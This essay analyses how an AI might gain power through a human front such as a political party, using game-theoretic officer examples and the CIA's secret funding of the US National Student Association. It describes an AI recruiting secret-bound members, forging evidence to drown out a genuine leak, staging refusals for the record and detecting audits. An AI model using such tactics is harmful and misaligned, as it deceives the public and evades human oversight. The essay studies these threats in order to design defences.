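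Ambiguous evidence deters officers less than clear evidence does, because it raises each officer's suspicion less and leaves him unsure how his colleagues have read it. If a vague report raises the general's suspicion only to 30 per cent, he needs a 66 per cent chance of victory to join. He joins if he expects six others to dismiss the report, since the party then has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A failed exposure may also weaken the next one, because everyone has seen the army stay with the party after an accusation.

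The news can even attract recruits by showing how strong the backer is. An officer who suspected nothing might have stayed loyal because he gave the party only a 50 per cent chance of winning. After an exposé, he believes there is an even chance that a superhuman planner controls the party, and he raises his estimate of its chance of winning to 80 per cent. The suspicion also raises the chance of victory he requires before joining, but only to 73 per cent, so he joins.

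### The students who worked for the CIA

In February 1967, American students learned that the CIA had been secretly funding the US National Student Association for fifteen years. The association was a confederation of student governments that ran campus programmes and sent delegates to meetings abroad. The CIA wanted it to compete with the Communist-controlled International Union of Students. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ties With CIA Got NSA Deferments, 91% of Funds*, the association's president, Eugene Groves, reported that it had received more than $3.3 million and that the CIA had at one point supplied 91 per cent of its budget.

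The CIA told only a few of the student association's officers about its role. Kramer, in *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much*, describes how it would choose a student it thought it could trust and secretly check his background. A current or former officer then told him that he might find it useful to know some things about the association's dealings with the government, and asked him to sign a security oath. He learned only after signing that he now worked for the CIA and could go to prison for 20 years if he revealed it. A front for an AI could recruit its witting members the same way, by binding them to secrecy before telling them about the AI.

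The association's supervisory board said the CIA had duped these officers. In a joint statement quoted in *The United States National Student Association* (Johnston 2009), twelve former presidents called that "arrant nonsense" and said they were proud of what the association had done in those years. Some of them had clearly seen the work as patriotic, so fear of prison can't be the only reason they kept quiet.

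The secret came out through Philip Sherburne, president in 1965–66, who wanted to end the arrangement. He broke his oath by telling his fundraiser, Michael Wood, who could not understand why he had so little control over fundraising. Wood later lost his job and took a 50-page memo to the magazine Ramparts. When Ramparts advertised its story, Groves confirmed the funding to the New York Times, and the State Department confirmed it the next day. According to a declassified CIA history held by the National Archives, Groves wanted an official admission because he thought it would protect the association's tax exemption and its staff's draft deferments. The admission also meant that nobody could reasonably dispute the funding.

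Members did not leave in large numbers. Johnston finds that membership grew from 288 colleges and universities in 1965 to 367 in 1968, the fastest growth in the association's history, and that no other funder withdrew. This is limited evidence that colleges were indifferent to the CIA's role, because student activism was spreading and membership had been rising before the scandal. The board also cut all ties with the CIA within days, and by then the CIA supplied only about 6 per cent of the budget. Colleges were therefore deciding whether to belong to an organisation that had just cut off its backer, which is an easier choice than whether to stay in a front.

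The International Student Conference, a federation of national student unions that the Americans had helped to found, fared much worse. Its secretariat asked for the American association's immediate suspension, as Salient's *Condemnation of Betrayal* (1967) reports, and falsely denied that it had taken CIA money itself. *British Students Stirred by CIA Case* (Meyer, 1967) reports that the British student union decided to keep its ties with the Americans, who had admitted the subsidy, since it had reportedly ended in 1965. But the union's president flew to the Netherlands to consider whether to leave the Conference, which had denied its own funding.

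By 1969 the British union and others had left. In Salient's *Student Conference faces dissolution* (1969), New Zealand's student president said that full confidence had never returned. The Conference collapsed that April. But it had also lost the CIA's money and, according to the CIA history, was already in decline by the mid-1960s, so it might have closed even if every member had trusted it again.

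A party exposed as an AI's front would probably try to follow the American students' example by announcing that it had dismissed the AI. The students could show that the payments had stopped, but the party would have the much harder task of showing that no copy of the AI was still advising its leader.

### When everyone calls everyone a puppet

Students had heard the charge before. Members of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group, had examined the association's annual reports and publicly concluded that it must be taking covert government money. They were right, but other groups were making different accusations. According to the National Archives history, segregationists had been saying since the 1950s that the association served Communist aims, and a conservative youth group called it soft on Communism. A student in 1966 could have heard from different political enemies of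 the association that it was helping the Soviet Union and that it was taking money from the US government.

False charges also gave guilty organisations a ready defence. When the Conference's secretariat denied its CIA funding, it blamed an atmosphere of hysteria like that of McCarthyism, the American campaign against supposed Communists in the 1950s.

If officers and voters came to regard serving an AI as disqualifying, accusations of it would have the same problem, because every faction would gain by accusing its rivals. In the earlier example, an accusation from a government that would accuse half of all innocent parties raised the general's suspicion only from 10 to 18 per cent. If the government accused every serious rival, his suspicion would stay at 10 per cent even when the charge was true.

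The remedy is to punish false accusations. If courts or voters did so severely enough that the government accused only one innocent party in 20, the same accusation would raise his suspicion to 69 per cent. But the punishment would also deter honest accusers with incomplete evidence, and early evidence about an AI's goals will nearly always be incomplete.

An AI could make the problem worse by helping its front contest the evidence. Suppose someone leaks genuine server logs showing that the AI manipulates the party's leader. The AI could release 19 forged sets the same afternoon, each incriminating a different organisation. Officers who knew that only one set was real, but couldn't tell which, would think each organisation had a 5 per cent chance of being the AI's front. Pointing out genuine mistakes in the accuser's report would be more persuasive than forgery, because independent experts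 would confirm them.

False accusations could also harm innocent groups. In the radio example, commanders who didn't believe the accusation still stayed loyal because they expected others to believe it. An unpopular government could use a false accusation in the same way to keep an army from recognising an opposition that had won an election.

### Raising the cost of joining

Governments could try to make exposure more credible or joining less attractive. The table shows how four measures would affect an officer who cannot influence the result. The officer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the faction is a front for an AI, and expects an AI's victory to harm everyone equally. The audit in the first row flags half of all fronts and 5 per cent of innocent parties.

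| Measure | What it changes | His threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An audit flags the party's AI | His suspicion rises to 53 per cent | 60% → 74% |
| The party discloses that it uses AI, as nearly all parties do | His suspicion barely rises | 60% → 60% |
| Foreign sanctions cost each person who joins 5 points, whoever wins | Joining is worth less | 60% → 75% |
| Foreign sanctions cost everyone in the country 5 points if the party wins | Victory is worth less to all, whether or not they joined | 60% → 60% |

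**Audits.** An audit would be the most direct way to change what officers believe, but the methods are immature. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe four defences against hidden loyalties and consider all of them seriously underdeveloped. Developers can secure the computers on which they train a system, check its training data, test the finished model by probing its behaviour or searching its weights for suspicious patterns, and monitor it in use. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned training examples even though it had exact information about how the data had been poisoned.

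*AI Integrity* also recommends that developers digitally sign each saved version of a model, so that nobody can secretly swap in another. The general's technicians could then confirm that the party was running the model its developer had released, but not whether that model had picked up hostile goals in ordinary training, without any tampering. The paper does consider misaligned systems, but mainly as attackers that might corrupt the training of their successors.

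Officers would also have to trust the auditor. Banerjee and Aarne warn that government assessments of political bias in AI could easily become politicised, and an assessment of whether the opposition's AI was loyal would be at least as contentious. It would help if one auditor examined every party's AI, including the government's, well before an election. A clean result would still be weak evidence of loyalty if the AI could tell it was being tested.

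Older disclosure laws mostly require a front to name its hidden backers. Since 1938 the United States has required people who do political work for foreign principals to register, and since 2016 Britain has required most companies to name the people who control them. These laws assume that the controller is a person, an organisation or a state. A company that an AI ran in practice could list its human shareholders and directors, and the entry might be lawful.

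Laws on disclosing AI mostly cover conversations with an AI. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and this requirement was due to apply from August 2026. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither rule would help the general much, because he is talking to a human envoy.

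A more useful rule would require a party to record when its leaders rejected the AI's advice and what happened next. These records would help show whether a human refusal changes anything. An AI could arrange some harmless refusals for the record, but prosecutors could at least charge a party for filing false records without having to prove what the AI wanted.

**Penalties for hosting.** Sanctions change the officer's payoffs rather than his beliefs. The table shows why their target matters. If foreign governments punish the whole country after the party wins, an officer who stayed loyal suffers as much as one who joined, so the threat gives officers no reason to stay out. A pivotal officer would take the threat more seriously because his choice would help bring the sanctions about. Sanctions on named individuals give everyone a reason to stay out, but they require foreign governments to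 know who joined.

Heavy penalties can also keep people who joined before the exposure from leaving. Suppose an officer who has already joined now thinks there is an even chance that an AI controls the party. If the government would punish him just as severely after he left, he has nothing to gain by leaving. If an amnesty cut his punishment from 20 points to 4, he would leave whenever the party's chance of winning was below 68 per cent.

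The amnesty should be for people who leave early, since an open-ended one would make joining less risky. Competition authorities use a version of this against price-fixing cartels by offering immunity or a lower fine to the first firm that confesses. Each member then worries that another will confess first. The first officer to leave a front could also bring evidence, which would make everyone else more suspicious.

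The American students got their assurance only after they had talked. *Prosecution Unlikely for NSA Officers* (Oregon Daily Emerald, 1967) reported the CIA's general counsel as saying that the government was unlikely to prosecute them, though they were not free to reveal everything. A student officer who had been sure of this in 1957 would have had one less reason to keep the secret. A government offering an amnesty also has a commitment problem, because it could arrest the officers once the danger had passed. A law that courts would enforce would be more believable than a general's private word.

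### Would a common danger unite people?

Some people expect an attempted AI takeover to provoke a united response. In a civil war each side has something to gain, but an AI's victory would be bad for nearly everyone, which gives people a reason to cooperate against it. They might cooperate quickly, since people in revolutions often start fighting as soon as they see a chance to succeed together. People who find this plausible still concede that humanity has a mixed record of cooperating on global problems.

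The argument is strongest when the AI acts openly. If all ten commanders are certain that the challenger is an AI that would harm them equally, none gains by joining. A human front hides this common interest. Suppose five commanders trust the accuser and put the chance that an AI is behind the party at 90 per cent, while the other five trust the party and put it at 5 per cent. If the party has a 70 per cent chance of winning, only the five who trust it join. All ten would lose if an AI won, but they split as they would in an ordinary political conflict.

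The student scandal shows that people can divide over facts nobody disputes. The former presidents defended the CIA's money as help for a free student movement, while radicals demanded that the association disband. Similarly, officers could all accept that an AI directed the party and still disagree about whether the party was worse than the government, particularly if the government relied on an AI they trusted no more than the party's.

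A commander who refuses to join an AI's front may still do nothing to stop the AI. Suppose each of the ten commanders would lose 100 points if the AI won, and each could reduce its chance of victory by ten percentage points by moving his troops against it. Moving is then worth 10 points to him, so if he puts the danger of moving at 12 points, he stays in barracks. If all ten moved, each would accept a danger of 12 points to avoid losing 100, but each would rather leave it to the others.
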